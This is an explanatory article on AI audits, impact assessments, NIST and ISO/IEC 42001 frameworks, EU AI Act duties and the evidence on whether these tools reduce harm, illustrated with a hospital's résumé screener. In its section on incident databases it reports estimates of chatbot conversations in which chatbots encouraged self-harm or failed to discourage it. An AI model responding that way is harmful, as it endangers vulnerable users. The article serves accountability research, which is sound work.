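# Algorithm audits and AI risk assessment tools: how they work and whether they reduce harm

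## What these tools are and how they differ from testing a model

Algorithm audits and AI risk assessment tools are methods for finding and limiting the harm that AI systems do to people. Employers, government agencies, online platforms and AI developers use them, as do researchers and journalists who examine systems from outside. They include questionnaires that an agency fills in before it starts using a system, company-wide procedures for managing risk, and examinations by auditors who check a system against a law or standard. Most of these involve testing an AI model at some point, so people easily mistake them for model testing.

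The word "audit" has two origins in this field: internal auditing and field experiments on discrimination. In internal auditing, a company's own auditors check its controls and report to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) date this practice to the 1930s. In the field experiments, two testers who are alike except for a trait such as ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers record whether the landlord treats them differently. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces algorithm audits to a 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues to apply this method to software. The two origins still cause confusion. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly use "audit" for a set of tests on a system's inputs and outputs, while people outside the technical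 fields mean a broader check on whether the system follows norms and regulations.

### One hiring system, seen through each tool

Suppose a software company (the developer) sells a system that sorts job applications, and a public hospital (the deployer) uses it to fill nursing posts. A model inside the system scores each résumé from 0 to 100. The hospital sets a cut-off at 50. Its recruiters read the applications above that score, and the hospital rejects those below it. Software of this kind is common, and the EU's AI Act, in an annex reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk.

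Harm here means a loss or wrong that people suffer, such as an unjust rejection, a false accusation or an injury. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) uses a similar definition, a setback to the interests of a person or group caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts damage to organisations and the planet. One example of harm at the hospital is a capable nurse never getting an interview because she took three years off to care for her father. A model's bad test score is not itself a harm, because the model hurts nobody until someone relies on it.

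A model evaluation measures what a model does on chosen inputs at one time. The developer's engineers take 2,000 old applications that recruiters had already sorted into 800 suitable and 1,200 unsuitable, run the model on them and count 160 disagreements, an error rate of 8%. Eighty of the 160 are suitable applicants who score below the cut-off, or one in ten of all suitable applicants. If the engineers look further, they find that 100 of the suitable applicants had a career break of more than a year, and that 30 of those 100 fall below the cut-off, compared with 50 of the other 700. The model therefore wrongly refuses 30% of the suitable applicants in one group and about 7% of the rest, a difference that the overall error rate doesn't show.

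Nothing requires the engineers to look further. Even a perfect score would not show that the model is fair, because the engineers score it against the recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters were prejudiced, a model that reproduced their choices exactly would have an error rate of zero. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance warns that AI systems in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

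A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The developer's staff might write down that the system will wrongly refuse people with career breaks (likely, and serious for those people) and that someone will steal the applicants' files (unlikely, but worse). Gomez and colleagues give an example of such a list for AI companies, with a numerical rating for each risk, an arrow showing its trend and the date of the last assessment. The evaluation measures the career-break problem but doesn't help assess the risk of theft.

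An impact assessment is a risk assessment focused on the people a system affects, usually a questionnaire that the deployer completes before using the system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out the AI Act's version, which requires a deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people are likely to be affected, what specific harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of two other listed kinds of system, so the hospital would have to complete an assessment but a supermarket chain using the same software would not. While completing the form, a hospital manager might realise that nurses returning from a career break could lose out, and that the refusal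 email gives them nobody to write to, which an engineer testing the model would have no reason to consider.

Some writers divide the two kinds of assessment differently. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia and Zhu (2024) reserve "risk assessment" for immediate harms and "impact assessment" for wider and longer-term effects, and class both as "evaluation". Anyone comparing claims about these tools has to check what each writer means by these terms.

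An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding that someone can be asked to act on. Suppose the hospital's auditors borrow the four-fifths rule, a convention from US hiring. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) explains that under this rule a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most selected group's. The auditors pull a year of records and find that 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 420 of 2,000 women (21%) scored above the cut-off. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives an impact ratio of 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the screener fails the rule. The auditors would also ask about things that no test set contains, such as whether recruiters ever read an application below the cut-off, and who chose the cut-off and why.

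In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system, but not the staff who build or run it. In an external audit, outsiders examine the system, either hired by the organisation or acting without its agreement. Groves notes that Meta commissioned a civil rights audit of its platform in 2020. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru independently tested companies' facial analysis systems on a diverse set of faces. Internal auditors can generally see more of the system. But Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, who interviewed 35 audit practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), warn that internal audits may also produce false assurance or close off remedies such as abolishing the system. This false assurance is usually called audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than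 anyone has shown it to be.

A risk management framework is a set of duties for finding, measuring, reducing and monitoring risks throughout a system's life. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls on organisations to document who is responsible for what, decide how often to review the process, test systems before deployment and regularly in operation, and have a procedure for retiring them. The hospital's version could fit on two pages. It might make the head of recruitment responsible for the impact ratio, give her sixty days to correct a figure below 0.8, and require a new check every quarter and after each software update. NIST's framework is voluntary, but the AI Act makes a similar process a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes it as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life.

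| Tool | What it examines | When | Against what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The model | Once, on one version | A benchmark or test set | A number; action is optional |
| Risk assessment | The system and its setting | Usually before launch, with updates | Likelihood and severity | A ranking of risks for managers |
| Impact assessment | The system's use on particular people | Before first use | The headings of a questionnaire | A completed form, sometimes sent to a regulator |
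| Audit | The system, the organisation or both | At intervals, or when an outsider decides to look | A law, a standard or a stated threshold | A finding, ideally with someone who must answer it |
| Risk management framework | How the organisation handles the system | Continuously | The law and the organisation's own tolerance for risk | Named people have to act, and to look again |

### Where a single test stops

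The rows overlap, and evaluations and audits overlap most. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the underlying assessment that auditors run on a model during an audit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) defines an external model audit as a model evaluation that an independent auditor performs to inform a judgement about whether deployment is safe. The hospital's auditors could run the engineers' script on the same 2,000 applications, and it would count as part of an audit because of who was running it and why. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an AI audit by the same two criteria, as any evaluation that is independent of the development process and done for accountability. Ojewale and colleagues add that evaluation is only one phase of an effective audit, which must also identify the harms worth looking for and find a way to address them or hold someone responsible.

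An accurate evaluation of a model can miss harm because the model is only one part of a larger system or organisation. Xia and Zhu give the example of a self-driving car. Testing the model that recognises objects during parking does not establish that the car is safe, since the car also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system or organisation from one component. They are writing about the developers of the most capable models, where harm can come from poor security or from a model that is never released. At the hospital, harm can come from the cut-off score. If applications double and the recruiters' hours do not, the hospital may raise the cut-off from 50 to 65. Many more suitable nurses would then fall below it, but the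 engineers' report would stay the same.

Testing models is still useful. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluation can give meaningful information about risk if it accounts for the context in which people use the model and traces how the model could lead to harm. For the screener, this would mean testing with the hospital's actual cut-off and mix of applicants. Gomez and colleagues regard audits of the model itself as the most direct signal of dangerous capabilities, because they examine the source of the risk and do not rely on later safeguards.

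The same authors rate that signal as the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards and leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Audits of whole organisations go out of date more slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between audits. The hospital could do this easily by writing the model's version number and the cut-off on the first page of the audit and treating the audit as void once either changes.

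The tools differ less in their criteria than the table suggests. Engineers can also set a pass mark before they run a test, and Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to do so, using metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. But a pass mark is useful only if it relates to the harm. If the hospital's auditors had used "error rate below 10%" as their criterion, the screener would have passed at 8%, and the hospital could have advertised the result. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that poorly designed standards can lead to ineffective audits and lend credibility to inadequate ones.

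An audit can also differ from a test by requiring someone to act on the findings. An engineer who discovers the 30% refusal rate need not do more than mention it to a colleague. Gomez and colleagues illustrate a stronger obligation with a sample finding from an internal audit, about a company that deletes its incident logs before investigators can use them. The entry includes a recommendation, management's reply, the department responsible for the problem and a due date, and the auditors will later want evidence that the department has resolved it. Outsiders who audit without consent can't impose such an obligation and depend on publicity. Even a legal mandate may not create one. Groves points out that New York City's hiring law makes employers publish the results of a bias audit but doesn't make them correct or remove a biased tool.

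### From a tool to less harm

For any of these tools to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone uses the tool on the system.
2. The tool turns up a real problem.
3. A person with the power to act learns of it.
4. That person changes the system or its use, or withdraws it. The term for this is remediation.
5. The people whom the system affects fare better.

If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, the share of problems that end in less harm is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. If every step succeeds half the time, that share is 1/32, or about 3%. Of 1,000 problems in systems like the screener, people would apply a tool to 500, find 250, report 125 to someone who could act, fix about 62 and reduce harm to the people affected in about 31.

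The 50% figure is invented and may be pessimistic, but the product is still only 33% at 80% per step, and 59% at 90%. A single weak step also limits what the others can achieve. If remediation is at 10% and every other step is at 90%, the product is 6.6%. Perfecting the tool's ability to find problems would raise that to 7.3%, whereas improving remediation to 50% would raise it to 33%. For someone who wants fewer unjust rejections, it therefore matters a good deal which step is weakest, and improving the test is often the wrong choice.

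Some evidence suggests that audits often fall short at the later steps. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and found many for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for communicating results or pressing for change. *AI auditing* describes product recalls, redesigns and bans as "fairly uncommon" results of AI audits. But Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. The first step can also fail. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites numerous studies in which the existence of a tool did not make it effective, because people have to adopt it inside organisations whose structure and culture can get in the way.

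A developer can fix a model without improving outcomes for the people it affects. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that career breaks no longer lower the score, and the impact ratio at the cut-off rises to 0.9. The recruiters then read the returning nurses' applications and reject them because of the same gaps. The fix also does nothing for the women rejected last year unless the hospital writes to them. *What Comes After Harm?* observes that research has concentrated on detecting and preventing harm, and that little of it offers a way to repair harm or gives the people who suffered it a say.

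The chain is a simplification that can understate or overstate how much an audit reduces harm. Kun draws accountability as a similar series of states with probabilities between them, in which outsiders request an explanation, the responsible party responds, the two sides debate, and then a judgement, a sanction and an update to the AI follow. His diagram also has arrows that run straight from the request or the debate to the update, because an organisation may repair its system as soon as someone asks questions, or earlier. If the developer hears that the hospital plans an audit and quietly fixes the career-break problem beforehand, harm falls, but the five-step product omits this benefit because no auditor found anything. The chain overstates the benefit when an audit gives false assurance. A hospital that receives a clean report on a bad screener may stop spot-checking the refused applications,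 and more nurses then lose out than if there had been no audit.

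## How to measure whether a tool reduces harm

Finding out whether a risk tool left people better off is much harder than counting the companies that use it, because it requires measuring the last of the five steps and comparing the result with what would have happened without the tool. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using the audit of the hospital's screener as the example. A proxy measure is something people record in place of harm, such as an error rate or a published report.

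| Evidence, weakest first | At the hospital | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People used the tool | The auditors completed an audit | Whether they found anything |
| Users liked it | Managers rate the audit template 4.5 out of 5 | Whether the template works |
| It found problems | An impact ratio of 0.70 | Whether anyone acted |
| The system changed | The developer retrained the model | Whether the change helped |
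| A proxy measure improved | The impact ratio rose to 0.9 | Whether more suitable nurses get jobs |
| Harm fell against a comparison group | Fewer suitable nurses lose out than at similar hospitals without an audit | Whether it would work elsewhere |

Most published evidence sits near the top of the table. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews 37 publications about 27 tools, including fairness-testing software and documentation templates. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, or how easy the tools were to use, and relied on small studies such as interviews. For seven of the tools, the review found no evidence that anyone used them. It also distinguishes efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, which is whether it makes a difference in practice. A new toolkit shows efficacy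 if engineers in a lab can use it to find a planted bias, but it might not be effective in practice because the same engineers might ignore it when facing a launch deadline.

Even reviews of the field may not require a comparison. *Impact of Responsible AI on the Occurrence and Resolution of Ethical Issues* (Boege, Milne-Ives and Meinert, 2024) is a plan for a review of how responsible-AI practices affect the occurrence of ethical problems. The plan's entry for what to compare those practices with is "Not applicable".

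The ranking has exceptions. If an agency switches off a system that makes false accusations, nobody needs a trial to show that the system's accusations have stopped. Whether people are better off still depends on what the agency uses instead.

### Study designs

Suppose the hospital has an audit in January, and the share of suitable applicants the screener rejects falls from 10% to 7% by December. The audit may be the reason, or the developer may have released a better model that year, or the hospital may have lowered its cut-off because it was short of nurses.

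Random assignment is the most direct way to separate a tool's effect from existing differences between the organisations that use it and those that don't. Researchers could randomly choose 100 of 200 hospitals for an audit, then compare wrongful refusals in the two groups a year later. Because the choice is random, both groups should contain similar proportions of careful and careless hospitals. A company could likewise give a new checklist to a randomly chosen half of its product teams. Researchers can also randomise how auditors are appointed, as they have in studies of pollution auditing, to learn whether one method works better than another.

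*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes what can spoil a trial. The guidelines cover trials that give people access to AI, but most of the threats also apply to trials of audits. One is contamination, where the comparison group gets some of the treatment. This could be severe for audits, since one developer often supplies many deployers. If audits at 100 hospitals persuade the developer to retrain its model, the 100 unaudited hospitals get the update too. Wrongful refusals then fall in both groups, and the trial finds no effect. Researchers could avoid this by randomising developers, but there may be only a dozen of them. Another threat is attrition, since the hospitals with the most embarrassing figures have a reason to stop supplying them. The guidelines also advise keeping the model version fixed during a trial, which doesn't suit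 a trial of audits because audits are partly meant to get the developer to change the model.

If researchers can't randomise, they can compare the change at audited organisations with the change at unaudited ones, a method called difference-in-differences. If wrongful refusals fall from 12% to 8% at audited hospitals and from 9% to 7% at the others, the estimated effect of the audits is (8 − 12) − (7 − 9), a fall of 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the audits. They probably wouldn't have if hospitals order audits after an unusually bad year, since the next year is likely to be better anyway. Researchers have also compared audited with unaudited face-analysis products.

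Laws with staggered start dates allow a similar comparison. If one state requires bias audits from 2027 and its neighbour from 2029, hiring in the neighbour during 2027 and 2028 gives some idea of what hiring in the first state would have looked like without the law. But the comparison can mislead, because legislators often act after a scandal, employers may change their software before the law starts, and an employer that hires in both states may well use the same software in both.

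If a law's effect grows over time, the simplest analysis can understate the effect or even reverse its sign. That analysis pools all states and years, so it partly compares states that adopt the law later with states that already have it. Comparing each state only with states that don't yet have the law avoids this problem. A more basic problem is that employers may not calculate impact ratios until the law requires it, which would leave no earlier figures for comparison.

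### Four traps

**More scrutiny produces more reports.** If the hospital adds a complaints address to its refusal email, complaints might rise from 4 a year to 40 while wrongful refusals fall. Researchers who counted complaints would wrongly conclude that the new address did harm. They can avoid this by measuring harm the same way in both groups, for example by having experienced nurses re-read a random sample of refused applications from every hospital.

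**Audited firms may already be the careful ones.** Suppose careful hospitals wrongly refuse 6% of suitable applicants, careless ones wrongly refuse 12%, and audits have no effect. If 80% of the hospitals that volunteer for an audit are careful, their average is 7.2%. If only 20% of the unaudited hospitals are careful, their average is 10.8%. The audited hospitals' rate is a third lower only because more of them were careful to begin with. If a regulator instead picks the worst offenders to audit, the comparison makes audits look less effective than they are.

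**Organisations may drop or relabel a tool.** A hospital that expects to fail could stop using the screener, or call its scores "advisory" to avoid the audit rule. The systems still being audited then look better on average because the bad ones have left. *Audit Cards* points out that companies have strong incentives to game audits. To avoid this bias, evaluators can keep every hospital in its original group and follow all its applicants, whatever the hospital now calls its software. They need the applicants' outcomes to tell whether dropping the screener helped or hurt them.

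**A proxy may improve even if harm does not fall.** The hospital could raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, by applying a higher cut-off to men so that 247 of the 1,000 pass instead of 300. Fifty-three men would lose interviews, but no more women would get one. Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. Test scores have a similar weakness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that results on safety benchmarks do not indicate how a model will perform after deployment.

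### How many decisions a study needs

Serious harms are often rare, and rare events take very large studies. Imagine that a government's software wrongly accuses 1 in 1,000 benefit claimants of fraud, and that an audit would reduce this to 0.75 in 1,000. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also test at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each group is:

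*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₂ is 0.00075, while 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives roughly 220,000 decisions in each group. At that size, researchers would expect about 220 false accusations without the audit and 165 with it, a gap of 55. Chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 20, so researchers using a smaller sample could easily miss the effect or find one that isn't there.

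The real requirement is probably higher. The trial guidelines set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the figure to about 370,000. Randomising whole benefits offices also increases the number needed, because decisions made in the same office tend to be similar. If each office handles 3,000 claims a year, 220,000 decisions means 73 offices in each group. If the offices' true error rates have a standard deviation of half the average, the number of decisions rises by about 75%, and each group needs around 128 offices. Someone also has to work out which accusations were false. Counting successful appeals instead would take less work, but an audit might change how many people appeal.

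Common harms are much easier to study than rare ones. To detect a fall in the screener's wrongful refusals from 10% to 7.5%, researchers would need only about 2,000 suitable applicants in each group, before allowing for similarities among applicants to the same hospital. The sample size required does little to justify the lack of an outcome study for hiring software.

### What incident databases count

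Public databases of AI incidents are a possible source of data on harm. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects publicly documented cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm qualifies if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a payment to a scammer who used voice cloning. Benchmark failures and chatbot errors that nobody relied on normally don't qualify. The editors do not independently adjudicate every claim.

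The AI Incident Database counts an event as one incident, regardless of the number of articles or victims. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. In one, Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongfully, and in another, a humanoid robot reportedly kicked a boy. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and looked for earlier cases. Some events happened years before they were added, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. By mid-November, the database had an entry numbered 1828.

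The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the far larger *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,000 entries in mid-November 2026. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The hazards include a warning by Geoffrey Hinton and other experts about superintelligent AI, and India's funding of a surveillance satellite network. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

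Duplicates and stories about a general problem can make up most of a count of AI incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's data for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories.

Even an error-free count of incidents couldn't show that a tool works. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count combines the amount of use, the frequency of harm per use and the chance that someone reports the harm. Suppose people use a kind of system 10 million times a year, 1 use in 1,000 causes harm, and 1% of harms reach a database, giving 100 incidents. A new audit law then halves the frequency of harm per use, while use doubles and reporting by journalists brings 2% of harms into the database.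 The database now shows 200 incidents, so the law appears to have failed even though each use is half as likely to cause harm.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases the number of incident reports, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as the systems become routine. A rising count therefore may not mean that harm is rising. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, cited a 50% yearly rise in incident reports from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. Comparing companies by incident count is also risky, because the counts may partly reflect how many people use their products. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025.

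A denominator, such as the number of uses or miles, turns a count into a rate. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but news stories are the wrong denominator because the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. Mengesha and colleagues tried to build a better denominator for chatbots. They estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

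These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data about its own users and models to every company's chatbot. Given that uncertainty, the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. The estimate also uses bad responses as a proxy for harm, though some users who received one will have come to no harm and others may have died. It doesn't separate the effect of any audit or assessment from that of newer models.

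The data on self-driving cars are much better. California makes companies report collisions when they test such cars on public roads, and also records the miles driven (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). For deepfakes, Abraham, Chen and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had starred the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. With collision and mileage data, a researcher can calculate each company's crash rate and see whether it falls after a safety audit. To credit the audit, the researcher would still need to compare those cars with similar ones from a company that didn't have an audit.

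## Risk management frameworks and certifiable standards

An organisation can follow NIST's framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to manage its AI risks, and can hire auditors to certify that it complies with the ISO/IEC standard. Developers of high-risk systems must also prepare for the duties in the EU's AI Act. Under all three, the organisation decides much of what counts as an acceptable risk.

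### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. These are split into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing something the organisation should have in place. Users don't have to follow a fixed order, although NIST expects most to set up govern first and then start on map. NIST is now revising this first version of the framework.

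| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The laws that apply, the organisation's tolerance for risk | Written policies, an inventory of AI systems, named people in charge |
| Map | The system's purpose, users, setting and cost of errors | A description of likely impacts, and a first decision on whether to go ahead |
| Measure | The risks from map, test data, complaints and appeals | Test results, and a list of risks that nobody has measured |
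| Manage | The results of map and measure, the budget | A decision on deployment, a plan for the main risks, a record of what risk remains |

Under NIST's govern function, the hospital would first list every AI system it uses, because departments often buy software on their own and nobody can manage the risks of a system they don't know about. The executives would then take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and set a risk tolerance, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. NIST also calls for a contingency plan for failures in high-risk systems from suppliers, so the hospital would need another way to sort applications if the developer withdrew the screener.

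In the map function, the hospital writes down what the screener is for, which laws apply, how recruiters will oversee it and what consequences its mistakes would have. It estimates how likely and how large each impact is, using past experience with similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the project. According to NIST, this should be enough for an initial go/no-go decision, including whether the job needs AI at all. The hospital could realistically decide that it doesn't, because reading all 3,000 applications it receives a year, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one recruiter's time.

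The Measure function covers model evaluations. NIST wants tests under conditions similar to those of deployment, and regular assessments that involve people who didn't build the system. It also wants a record of the risks that the organisation can't or won't measure, since managers could otherwise assume that those risks are low. But the subcategory on fairness only requires the organisation to evaluate bias and document the results. It sets no pass mark, so a system with an impact ratio of 0.70 can meet it as well as one with a ratio of 0.95.

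In the manage function, an organization decides whether to deploy the system and how to respond to serious risks. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. The hospital could mitigate the career-break problem by having recruiters read every application with a gap in it. It could transfer some of the risk through a contract that makes the developer pay for discrimination claims, avoid the risk by not using the screener, or accept it and record why. The framework allows the hospital to transfer or accept the risk, although neither response gets more nurses an interview. NIST also expects the hospital to have a way to switch off the screener, a process for appeals, and a procedure for telling affected people about errors.

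An organisation can therefore follow the framework faithfully without reducing harm. The framework's value depends on the risk tolerance the organisation sets and on whether the person responsible has the authority to enforce it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, procedures and records for AI.

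The organisation first decides which of its systems and activities to include and records them as the scope. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks and, separately, how each system could affect individuals and society. They use the results to write a plan for treating the risks and a statement of applicability. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and in the statement the organisation explains why it adopted or left out each one. The organisation then has to carry out the plan, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct any problems the audit found.

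ISO sells the standard but doesn't certify anyone. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read its documents and then interview staff and sample records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

A certificate for the screener's developer would attest that its management system met the standard's requirements, within the stated scope, at the time of the audit, but not that the screener is accurate or fair. The auditors would check that the developer has a procedure for assessing bias and that staff follow it. They could read the test showing that the model wrongly refuses 30% of suitable applicants with career breaks and still recommend a certificate, if the developer had assessed that risk by its own criteria and recorded a decision to accept it. The scope might not include the screener, and it would not include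 the hospital's choice of cut-off, because the certificate belongs to the developer.

The meaning of "risk" also differs. ISO's risk standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. A developer thinking in those terms might worry more about losing a big customer than about the nurses. The separate assessment of effects on individuals and society partly corrects for this, but the developer still decides how much weight to give it.

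ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) offers guidance on managing AI risks, but organizations can't be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for the certification bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It should make certificates more consistent, but the auditors still examine procedures and don't test the product.

### Scoring risks with a matrix

Many organisations that use these frameworks decide which risks matter most with a risk matrix. Staff rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings. The hospital's managers might rate wrongful refusals 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which makes 15, and the theft of applicants' files 2 and 5, which makes 10. They would deal with the refusals first. Organisations often also colour scores above some threshold red and require a senior manager's approval for any red risk.

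A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the probability and loss scales both run from 0 to 1 and are divided into five equal bands, so that anything between 0.4 and 0.6 rates a 3. Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.59 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.81 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.17 |

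Risk B scores 10 and risk A scores 9, although the expected loss from A is twice as large. If the red zone starts at 10, the organisation will spend its money on B, the smaller risk. The ratings don't show where a risk lies within its band, and A is near the top of both its bands while B is near the bottom of both. Risks in A's cell can have an expected loss from 0.16 to 0.36, and those in B's cell from 0.16 to 0.40. These ranges are almost the same, so the difference between a 9 and a 10 means very little.

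Many organisations use bands that grow by a factor of ten, such as once a century, once a decade and once a year. These bands handle rare disasters better, but multiplying the ratings is then a mistake. If each step up means ten times the likelihood or ten times the loss, a risk rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for loss has about the same expected loss as one rated 2 and 4 or one rated 1 and 5. Multiplication gives them scores of 9, 8 and 5, so the rare catastrophe ranks lowest. Adding the ratings would give all three risks a score of 6.

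In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common, a matrix can produce decisions worse than random ones. Cox also proved that if every red risk is to be larger than every green one, no cell in the lowest band for likelihood or severity can be red, because those bands include risks close to zero. With equal bands, an organisation therefore has to choose between a matrix that is inconsistent and one that can never flag a very unlikely catastrophe as red.

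Cox also complained that the ratings are subjective. One manager might rate a wrongful refusal as minor, thinking of a single lost interview, while another might rate it as major, thinking of a year of lost interviews. The same facts would then score 5 × 2 = 10 or 5 × 4 = 20.

There is still a reasonable case for using a matrix. The 10% figure concerns random pairs and counts every ambiguous comparison as a failure. If one risk is in a higher band than another for both likelihood and severity, the matrix always ranks them correctly. Nobody at the hospital knows whether the chance of a theft is 0.21 or 0.35, so a calculated expected loss could be falsely precise. Filling in a matrix also gets a recruiter, an engineer and a lawyer to discuss the same list, and leaves a record that an auditor can challenge. Cox himself recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the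 ratings, rather than a ban.

These arguments are good reasons to use a matrix as a first sort. They are much weaker where a score decides whether anyone has to act, because errors matter most near the threshold. For risks near the threshold, the hospital would do better to write down a range for the number of people affected and compare those ranges directly. It can estimate wrongful refusals from a sample, so it doesn't need to reduce them to a score from 1 to 5.

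### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial copy of the text. The Act doesn't say how to combine the two.

Under Article 9, as published by the European Commission with the 2026 amendments, the developer of a high-risk system has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimates using data collected after the sale. The developer should remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A risk matrix doesn't help in judging the overall risk,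 because it scores one hazard at a time and twenty moderate risks may add up to a serious one.

Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and it covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The screener's developer would probably have to warn hospitals that a higher cut-off shuts out more returning nurses, but it wouldn't have to do anything about a hospital with too few recruiters.

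The developer also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen elements, including the risk management system, data management, testing, the reporting of serious incidents, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small company can have a smaller system, but it must protect people equally well.

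Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that developers assess their own systems in seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
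|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The developer if it has fully applied the official standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
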